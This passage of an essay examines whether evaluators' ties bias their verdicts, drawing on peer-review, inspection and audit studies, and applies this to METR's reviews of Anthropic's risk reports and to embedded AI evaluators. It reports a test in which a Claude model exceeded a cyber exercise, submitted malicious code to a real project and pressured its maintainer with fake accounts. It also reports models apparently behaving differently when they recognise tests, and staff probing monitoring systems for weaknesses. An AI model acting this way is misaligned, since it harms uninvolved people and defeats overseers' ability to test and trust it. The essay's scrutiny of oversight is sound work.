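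Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly original proposals, where originality was measured by unusual combinations of keywords. Boudreau and colleagues suspect that experts misjudge ideas that don't fit what they already know. This part of the study is less conclusive because the researchers could not vary a proposal's originality while keeping everything else the same.

### Friends and schools of thought

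Reviewers usually know whose work they are judging, and several studies have found that they favor people they have ties to. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a Swedish fellowship competition in which reviewers gave applicants from their own institutions an extra 0.22 points on a 0-to-4 scale. In Italy, professors who decided on promotions favored their own colleagues and co-authors.

These decisions involve predicting what someone will do, and a reviewer who knows the candidate may have useful private information. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked whether ties still matter when the work is finished and the manuscript should contain everything a reviewer needs. They studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important. It also has almost unlimited space, so accepting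 one paper does not mean rejecting another.

The study measured closeness as the number of steps between a reviewer and the nearest author in a network of co-authors. A past co-author is one step away, and a co-author of a co-author is two. Each step closer raised the score by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Reviewers who had written papers with an author therefore scored the manuscript about 0.22 points higher than reviewers three or more steps away.

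Co-authors and reviewers two steps away in the co-authorship network were both more generous than reviewers farther off. Favoritism towards friends could explain the co-authors' reviews, but reviewers two steps away had little to gain from being generous. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that "schools of thought" play a central part. Scientists who are close in the network tend to agree about which methods are sound, so a reviewer can honestly find a paper convincing because it rests on the same assumptions as the reviewer's own work.

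The journal chose its reviewers for their expertise rather than at random, and the study had no independent measure of whether the manuscripts were valid. Close reviewers may have been too kind, or distant ones too hard on unfamiliar methods. The role of schools of thought is also an inference from the pattern of scores, since nobody asked the reviewers what they believed.

If the inference is right, removing an author's friends from a panel will not remove the bias. Teplitskiy and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers from different professional networks, and they mention a physics committee that did something similar. When all the reports on one proposal came from a single camp, a member complained that the reviewers "belonged to a mutual admiration society" and asked for more reports.

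Edelmann (2017) examined which of two opposing petitions scientists signed in the dispute over dangerous pathogens. Their collaborators' positions and their own research focus both helped predict their choice. This is better evidence that scientists' networks and opinions overlap than the backgrounds of a few prominent signers, but it doesn't show whether collaborators had persuaded one another or had worked together because they already agreed.

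### What inspectors believe and what they do

Attitudes may have less effect on an inspector's decisions than one would expect. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing home inspectors, some of whom had managed nursing homes, and found that regulatory capture consisted of three separate attitudes. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathized with the particular difficulties homes had in meeting the standards, and some were reluctant to be tough.

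Former senior managers tended to be less tough in their attitudes. But a past job in the industry did not predict whether inspectors identified or sympathized with it, while wanting a future job there did. This fits the theory that regulators respond to rewards, although inspectors who already identified with the industry might want to work there for that reason.

The inspectors' attitudes and careers explained little about how tough they were in practice. This is a reason not to infer too much from surveys like the one in 1980 that found almost unanimous support for nuclear power at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Officials may express their sympathies in a questionnaire and still apply the rules as written.

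One possible reason is that inspectors rarely disagreed about how well a home met the standards. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, report that separate ratings of the same home's compliance had a reliability of 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 is complete agreement. The equivalent figure for reviewers at *PLOS ONE* was 0.19. The two studies may have calculated reliability differently, but the gap is so large that the inspectors clearly agreed far more. Personal sympathies can't change ratings much if almost any inspector would give the same one, though the inspectors could all have been lenient in the same way.

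Inspectors can be lenient toward a nursing home even when they agree it is bad and have no sympathy for it. *Regulating Aged Care* describes an American home where a patient had died after nurses failed to attempt resuscitation. The inspectors found rodent droppings and serious problems with almost every aspect of care, and thought the home should probably close. But they took only weak action, because a lawyer for another home had recently questioned them harshly and they did not want to go through that again.

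The Australian study also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. This can make an agency softer even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an agency's inspectors are tough. Each year 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the soft ones leave, and half of all replacements are tough. Over time the share of tough inspectors will fall to one third.

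Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on a lasting trait that comes from a past job. They therefore opposed strict limits on hiring inspectors from the industry and on inspectors leaving to work there. Their evidence against limits on hiring is stronger than their evidence against limits on leaving, because the hope of a future industry job predicted two of the three attitudes.

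### Shared politics and shared origins

Recent research on company accounts has looked more directly at shared beliefs. Auditors resemble reviewers of safety cases because both check claims that a company makes about itself. *Do differences in engagement partners' and audit committee members' political ideologies influence effective oversight of the financial reporting process?* used records of political donations to compare the political views of the lead auditor with those of the audit committee, the board members who oversee financial reporting. Companies had better financial reports when these views differed more. The relationship was strongest where the accounting was complex or information about the company was uncertain.

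The proposed explanation is that people with different politics are less complacent and less willing to rely on each other. But the auditor and the committee are both overseers, so the result suggests that overseers who think alike may fail to check one another, not that they go easy on managers who share their views. Companies that choose politically varied overseers may also be better run in other ways.

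Shared origins are also associated with lower audit quality. *Auditors' hometown ties and audit quality* found that audits were worse when the auditor in charge and the auditor who reviewed the work came from the same place. The association was weaker for clients under stronger outside supervision. In India, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues found lower audit quality when the lead auditor and the company's chief executive spoke the same language. Those auditors also sold the company more non-audit services, so business interests may account for part of the effect.

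People may not notice when shared beliefs influence their judgments. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said*, tested whether economists' agreement with a statement depended on who had supposedly made it. They found clear evidence of both ideological bias and deference to authority, although 82 percent of the economists said people should pay attention only to a statement's content. An overseer's sincere claim to be neutral is therefore weak evidence of neutrality.

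### Why the results differ

The studies seem to conflict only if closeness means the same thing in all of them.

| Evaluators | What they shared | Did they know whose work it was? | Verdicts when closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical school experiment | Topic | No | Harsher |
| NIH committees | Topic, and a record of citing the applicant | Yes | More favorable, but more discerning |
| *PLOS ONE* reviewers | Professional network, and probably methods | Yes | More favorable |
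| Australian inspectors | Past work in the industry | Yes | Softer attitudes, little difference in enforcement |
| Indian auditors | Language | Yes | Worse audits |

Boudreau and colleagues discuss why their result differs from Li's. Their evaluators did not know the authors' names and worked alone, whereas NIH committees know who has applied and discuss the applications together. The difference in how the two studies measure closeness may matter more. Boudreau and colleagues measure it by shared topic, but two scientists can share a topic while disagreeing about everything important in it. Li measures it by whether a reviewer has cited the applicant, which usually means the reviewer found the work useful, so her measure probably captures some respect or agreement as well as knowledge.

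The most plausible reading is that knowing a subject makes people more critical of work on it, while ties to the authors and agreement with them make people more generous. Insiders often have all three, and their verdict depends on which is strongest. Hiding the authors' names removes much of the effect of friendship and leaves the effect of knowledge. This is rarely possible with large technologies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, could not have reviewed Davis-Besse without knowing which plant it was.

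None of these studies measured whether evaluators shared a goal, such as preventing a disaster, with the people they judged. Co-authors may want the same experiment to succeed without sharing a broader goal, and two people who vote for the same party may disagree about a particular danger. So the studies do not directly estimate how shared concern about a hazard affects a verdict.

*Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) studies Italy's system for approving academic promotions, which randomly draws five evaluators for each committee from a pool of volunteers. It covers around 300,000 evaluation reports and compares committees that, by chance, included different numbers of highly productive researchers. If someone recorded evaluators' beliefs before a similar lottery, they could test whether evaluators who shared an applicant's goals gave more favorable verdicts.

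### When expertise is worth the bias

Li's estimate suggests that excluding insiders can do more harm than good, but it concerns the average quality of research grants. Excluding them can be the better choice when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a panel of insiders and a panel of outsiders each review 1,000 projects, 100 of them too dangerous to approve. The insiders judge more accurately overall but are slightly biased towards approval.

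| Panel | Dangerous projects approved | Safe projects blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Outsiders | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The insiders make far fewer mistakes overall, but they give five more false clearances than the outsiders, who raise 135 more false alarms. The outsiders are therefore the better panel only if a false clearance is more than 27 times as bad as a false alarm (135 ÷ 5 = 27). That ratio would be absurdly high for most research grants, but it could be far too low for a project that might start a pandemic.

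A better option might be to keep the insiders and correct for their bias. Boudreau and colleagues suggest adjusting scores for how generous each evaluator usually is and how close the evaluator is to the topic. An agency could also ask insiders to find the problems and let others decide whether to approve the project. This would use the insiders' knowledge while limiting the effect of their sympathies, though friendly insiders might still leave out a problem that only they could find.

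The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025), in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, found that when reviewers' differing viewpoints create uncertainty, journal editors side with the most negative reviewer. Under this rule, one critical reviewer can outweigh several friendly ones, which guards against false clearances but produces more false alarms. The biosecurity board that voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's bird flu paper in 2012 followed its majority, but the same votes would have blocked publication if it had followed its most negative members.

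Correcting for bias is harder when disasters are rare. The medical school could compare 15 scores from each evaluator with the scores that others gave the same proposals, and Li could follow thousands of applications until the research appeared. Someone who reviews only a few unusual safety cases gives too few verdicts for anyone to correct their bias this way.

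## The ties and published verdicts of AI evaluators

By November 2026, METR had published five reviews of AI developers' risk reports, all about Anthropic. Five is too few to measure a reviewer's bias, but the reviews are detailed, and METR is fairly open about its ties to the companies it studies.

### Money, access and friends

METR says it publishes evidence about advanced AI "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes." It warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems that are more capable than people and have conflicting goals, though it also thinks the technology could do enormous good. Critics don't have to infer METR's concern about the hazard from where its staff used to work, because METR gives that concern as its reason for existing.

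METR gets most of its income from donations. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to *Updates*, its list of publications. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has taken no money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from people who work at the leading ones.

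METR does accept free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They have given it access and free "tokens," the units in which companies charge for the text their models read and write. METR describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It has $71 million in pledges and could probably pay for some of this itself. But only Anthropic can let METR see Anthropic's internal documents, so METR depends on the companies more for such access than for free tokens.

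METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. In one disclosure, quoted in the critical essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR acknowledged that some of its staff had "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosted some AI company staff. When ties like these influence a regulator, Kwak calls it cultural capture. A ban on company donations does not address such ties.

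Another evaluator, Apollo Research, charges the companies. It explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price, refuses any payment that depends on the result, and takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. Apollo's mission, much like METR's, is to reduce or prevent the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks.

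Apollo's rules stop a client from paying more for a good result, but a client who dislikes a result can still hire someone else next time. METR avoids that problem by working without a fee, although a company that dislikes its conclusions could offer it less access. Apollo's published rule on recusal covers financial interests, so it would not require an evaluator with close friends at a company to step aside.

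Curi reported two personal connections in September 2026, after METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The first was that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second was that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models.

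The spokesperson's reply addresses the timing of one appointment, not the general closeness of the field. Among Australian nursing home inspectors, hoping for a future industry job predicted their sympathies better than having held one in the past. If AI evaluators are similar, knowing how many of them hope to work at an AI company later would be more useful than knowing about the move from Anthropic.

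### Five reviews of one company

In each review, METR judges whether the risk is as low as Anthropic claimed and whether Anthropic made a good case for that claim. Most of the reviews concern misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The rest concern automated research, in which AI does the work of scientists and engineers, including those who build AI.

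| Review | Subject | Did METR agree that the risk was low? | What did METR think of Anthropic's case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Yes | Good enough, with some weak arguments |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Several supporting claims were weak |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Yes | Inadequate |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment of models as of July 2026 | Yes, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment with confidence |
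| November 5, 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026 | Yes | It understated how much AI was speeding up research |

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) made the company's first argument of this kind, partly as practice for obligations the company might later have under its own safety policy. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible, based on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide what it was doing during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

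METR rated 16 claims in the argument, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the other two. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR thought this was unlikely, and the possibility only slightly reduced its confidence.

METR's smaller objections to the claim about complex tasks all pointed towards more danger. For example, it thought Opus 4 could plausibly do hour-long programming tasks reliably if someone spent enough on supporting software. A reviewer who wanted to flatter Anthropic had no need to raise such points, but a friendly reviewer could also have raised them with little risk, because none changed the conclusion.

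Anthropic cut some details from the public version, including how it trained its models and filtered their training data. METR saw the full text and thought the cuts reasonably balanced Anthropic's commercial interests with the public's interest in openness. But it asked the company to summarize the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and Anthropic added some information about this.

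Anthropic also dealt with many of METR's original objections before the review was final. An early version listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three and nine. Counting only the published objections could therefore make an effective reviewer look lenient.

**March 2026.** Anthropic made much the same claim about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time, though, METR found problems in multiple places in the reasoning. The main one was that Opus 4.6 might have recognized the tests in Anthropic's alignment assessment, which are meant to reveal whether a model is misaligned, and behaved differently during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more.

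METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are good evidence against frequent harm but weak evidence against a rare catastrophe, just as a decade without an accident at one reactor would be.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version of its report, shared a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. On March 3 Anthropic sent METR a revised report, and METR expected the company to update the public version along the same lines. METR reviewed both versions but told readers to rely on its review of the original. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise a company could submit a poor argument, let the reviewer repair it and be judged only on the result.

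The next review, in May 2026, was about whether Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, could cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic rated this risk very low too, based partly on a survey about how people inside the company used the model.

METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown how difficult it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." In a hypothetical survey of ten people, that would shift the result by ten percentage points. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

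METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Redactions mattered less this time, and METR again wrote a second review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

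**October 20, 2026.** Anthropic published its next risk report in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the 186-page document, identifies this as the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could no longer point to months without a major incident.

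The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the main claims. Anthropic considered it unlikely that its models had strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely that they had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company. If they did have it, Anthropic thought it "somewhat likely" that something would prevent or limit the catastrophic harm. (The document also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is the family of models under assessment.)

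Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

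The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In October 2025, by contrast, METR had considered the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had the right to veto the three reviewers' review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing its comments, the reviewers made only minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

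**November 5, 2026.** The last review returned to automated research, this time with much better access. In August, Anthropic had also rated this risk "low". Its policy set an early warning threshold at twice the pace of AI progress before AI began to speed it up. The company said it had not reached the threshold, but was less sure of this than before.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, and said Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March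 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

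Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. So the company moved towards METR's position without conceding that its August assessment had been wrong. Given the timing, METR's work may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was also getting new evidence from its own models throughout those months.

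### A government tester's account

The AI Security Institute found more alarming behavior, partly because of how it had set up its test. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off.

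Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. It disclosed the episode in August and no longer leaves internet access on by default.

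In October the institute published a longer investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often. They also remarked more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests. METR had raised a similar worry about Opus 4.6 in March.

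The institute published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. Anthropic was also blunt, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." The two investigations came out together and agreed on the main facts, so they don't show whether the institute is stricter than the company.

Sympathy is also less likely to affect this kind of finding than METR's reviews. Two people who read the same 43 records should count similar numbers of unauthorized actions, much as Australian inspectors gave nearly identical ratings to the same nursing home. But they could easily disagree about whether a catastrophe is unlikely enough to call the risk "low."

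### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access to its internal tools and systems, which gave METR a much closer view of the company. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that this access was nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that the company also provided computers and a place to work. METR's October 20 review was undertaken before the announcement, and its reviewers did not have this access.

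Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto what they publish about its risks, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

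The loss of the veto is a real change for Anthropic's reports. Until then, readers couldn't know whether the published reviews were the only ones, because a vetoed review would never have appeared. Nothing suggests that Anthropic vetoed any, but the published reviews were weaker evidence because it could have.

The right to redact still matters. In November METR could state its conclusions about the pace of research, but most of the best evidence for them stayed secret. A delay can also matter, because a warning about a model is less useful once the company has replaced that model with a stronger one.

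Evaluators who work inside a company will probably learn more about it and make more friends there. They can question the people who ran an experiment and notice what a written report leaves out. They will also see those people every day. METR's November review was much better informed than its October one and no less critical, but the arrangement was only three weeks old when the November review appeared.

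### Why the record cannot show leniency or severity

METR has accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all five reviews, but its criticism of the reasoning went from mild to severe by May 2026. Several kinds of reviewer could have produced this record. A fair reviewer could have, if the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe and Anthropic argued the point badly. A lenient reviewer could have admitted every flaw but declined to draw the unwelcome conclusion. A severe reviewer could have demanded far more proof than a low risk calls for but been unable to deny that the risk was low.

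Five agreements do little to distinguish these possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fair reviewer would accept claims like Anthropic's 95 percent of the time and a lenient one 99 percent. The fair reviewer would then have a 77 percent chance of accepting all five, and the lenient one 95 percent. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now put the probability of leniency at about 55 percent. Even this overstates the evidence, because it treats the five cases as independent, when two of the reviews concerned Opus 4.6 and two others concerned the same August report.

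Nobody knows the true level of risk either, and the absence of a catastrophe so far is little help in estimating it. Anthropic's ratings are mostly words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely," and two reviewers who agree that a risk is "low" might be thinking of probabilities that differ by a factor of ten. If Anthropic and METR each gave a probability, readers could at least see how much their estimates differed.

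The most serious gap is the lack of matched reviewers. To test whether METR's ties affect its verdicts, someone without those ties would have to judge the same confidential material. The only other reviewers known to have seen comparable material in 2025 were Anthropic employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, who wrote an internal review of the first report. Comparing their review with METR's could show what difference being an employee makes, but not the effect of a fear of AI, because Anthropic's safety staff presumably share that fear.

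Comparing an evaluator's work across companies would also help, because an evaluator whose leniency comes from trust should go easier on a developer it admires than on that developer's rivals. METR has come close to running this test unintentionally. In March 2026 it announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it announced that one of its staff and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found a number of new weaknesses. But the systems differed, the tests were seven months apart and the second team had two people instead of one, so the results don't show whether METR tried equally hard at both companies. METR has not reviewed an OpenAI risk report in the way it has reviewed Anthropic's.

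The harsher tone of the later reviews is also hard to interpret. METR may have become stricter, perhaps because it had more money and its critics were louder. But Anthropic's models also became more capable between October 2025 and November 2026, so the same argument for their safety would have deserved more criticism at the end than at the start. The reviews also differed in subject and in how much evidence METR could see.

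METR's reasons for agreeing are more informative than the agreement itself. In March it relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, in May on its own tests and the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field, and in October mainly on the models' limited capabilities. Each of these reasons becomes weaker as models improve. Continuing to accept "low" once they no longer hold, if Anthropic's safeguards and alignment tests are no better than METR now thinks they are, would be much stronger evidence of leniency than anything in the first five reviews.

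## Arguments from the precedents to AI evaluators

AI evaluators have published so few verdicts that most of their critics base their arguments on who the evaluators are. Some expect them to be too soft on AI companies, as nuclear regulators often seemed to be on the companies they oversaw, while others expect them to exaggerate the danger, as skeptics accused climate scientists of doing.

### The charge of softness

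The charge depends on three claims: that evaluators are close to the companies, that closeness makes people lenient, and that nothing else in the system makes up for that leniency.

Critics have plenty of evidence that AI evaluators are close to AI companies. The ControlAI adviser points out that METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that senior staff at the UK's AI Security Institute came from the same companies. Bak-Coleman also looks at funding. In his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities set up evaluation groups, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluation groups. (He used AI to help map these links and asked readers to report mistakes.) He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and their evaluators were funded through a charity called "Carboniferous Giving."

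Gyges holds METR to the standard for accountants. An auditor who had lived with or dated the people they audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under that standard.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has an independence standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard is full of loopholes. Its employment question covers only whether an evaluator works for the company at the time of the evaluation, so it misses anyone who has just left or is about to join. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, yet the answer to the employment question was "No." Bak-Coleman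 found this in METR's own disclosures.

This case is a small test of whether closeness to an industry makes overseers lenient. Among Australian nursing home inspectors, those who wanted a future job in the industry had more sympathy for it. Here, despite the job talks, the assessment supported METR's complaint that Anthropic had understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Nobody can tell whether the assessment would have been harsher without the talks. It is also unclear how unwelcome the finding was to Anthropic, since a company preparing to sell shares may be glad for investors to read that its models are improving quickly.

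The nuclear precedent supports the charge only in part. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote nuclear power, AI evaluators have no duty to promote AI, and some of them would be happy to see it slow down. But like the nuclear regulators, they depend on what companies tell them, so an evaluator could wrongly clear an AI system even with no sympathy for the company.

A reader of the ControlAI adviser's essay replied that expertise is rare, that financial regulators and banks also exchange staff, and that critics should judge what evaluators do rather than whom they know. The adviser had mentioned that the head of safety at the US government's AI institute once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. The reader answered that housemates can disagree, and do so in public. The adviser replied that a tie can be evidence of bias without proving it, and is useful evidence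 because ties are harder to fake than good intentions.

The adviser is right about the logic, but the weight of the evidence depends on how often people with such ties are lenient. Past industry jobs were a weak predictor of how tough the Australian inspectors were in practice. Recent jobs, close friendships and job offers may matter more, which is a reason to close the gaps in AEF-1 even if most of the people who get through them are honest.

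The scarcity of experts is a real constraint, as the United States and Japan found when they had to staff new nuclear regulators largely from the old ones. But it justifies using some insiders, not relying on them alone. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to bring in several organizations with differing viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. Some signatories come from outside the community most worried about human extinction from AI, including Joy Buolamwini, who is known for research on racial bias in facial recognition.

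Besides METR, Anthropic already works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. A consulting firm's staff probably have fewer friends in AI safety than METR's do, but the firm may hope to sell other services to the company it is evaluating.

The ControlAI adviser also objects that development continues unless evaluators find signs that a model is dangerous. The adviser thinks this puts the burden of proof on the public, when companies should have to prove that their work is safe. The AI Security Institute itself says that its tests do not aim to designate any system as "safe." Nuclear regulators shifted the burden of proof in much the same way at Davis-Besse. Even people with no ties to the industry would probably be lenient under such a rule.

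The reader replied that companies have no burden of proof until a law gives them one. Congress, for example, did not require American drug makers to show that their products worked until 1962. Risk reports partly meet the adviser's objection, because they require the developer to argue that the risk is low. But METR's finding in May 2026 that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate did not oblige the company to do anything.

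The adviser also says that insiders have privately admitted they would lose access to models if they spoke against the companies. These insiders are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the claim. METR's experience is some evidence against it, because Anthropic gave METR more access than it had ever had five months after the critical review in May. But METR has not yet told the public that an Anthropic model poses a high risk, which would be a harder test of the company's tolerance.

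### The charge of alarmism

The opposite charge is that evaluators' beliefs lead them to overstate danger. Many belong to, or have links with, a movement that takes the risk of human extinction seriously, so critics expect them to interpret ambiguous results as signs of danger.

Senior American officials attacked that movement in September 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric," and Emil Michael, another Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous." Forlini reports that the Trump administration wants to avoid regulation because it fears losing ground to China and hurting the stock market, and that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit wider worries about AI. The charge that evaluators exaggerate could still be true, but the officials were attacking a philosophy. To prove the charge, they would need a test result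 or a forecast that overstated the danger.

The evaluators' fear is also common outside effective altruism. Forlini cites a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers a different accusation, that AI companies talk about doom to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors, but much of his answer applies here. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

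He also names people who gave up money or position to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's highest award for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Alexander adds that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry.

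This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and did not originate in the companies' marketing, but weaker evidence that it is justified. Researchers who have never met an effective altruist may still have read the same arguments, and people who answered the survey may have been more worried than those who didn't. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton, is not worried, although Alexander notes that he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. None of this shows how a worried person would interpret a particular test. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of catastrophe this century could still report correctly that today's model failed to copy itself to another computer.

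The climate precedent supports the charge of alarmism less than those who make it might expect. Climate scientists' best-documented exaggerations were about the effects of warming on people and nature, not about temperature or sea level. If AI evaluators resemble climate scientists, they should rarely exaggerate when counting what a model did in a test, and do so more often when describing how a catastrophe might unfold.

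Amodei has made a forecast of the second kind, although he is a developer rather than an evaluator. In September 2026 he wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The absence of an attack by September 2027 would not prove him wrong, because he predicted only what a swarm could be capable of. Evaluators who want to answer the charge of alarmism should publish forecasts that can turn out wrong, such as the probability that a model will pass a named test by a given month.

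METR's reviews also don't fit the charge of alarmism well. METR had access to Anthropic's internal risk reports and five chances to say publicly that the risk was high, but each time it agreed that the risk was low.

### Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors

Both sides of this argument compare the evaluators inside AI companies to older kinds of overseers. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down and proposed that outsiders check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised such evaluators access like that of employees and named the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Bak-Coleman thinks the plan is modeled on the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

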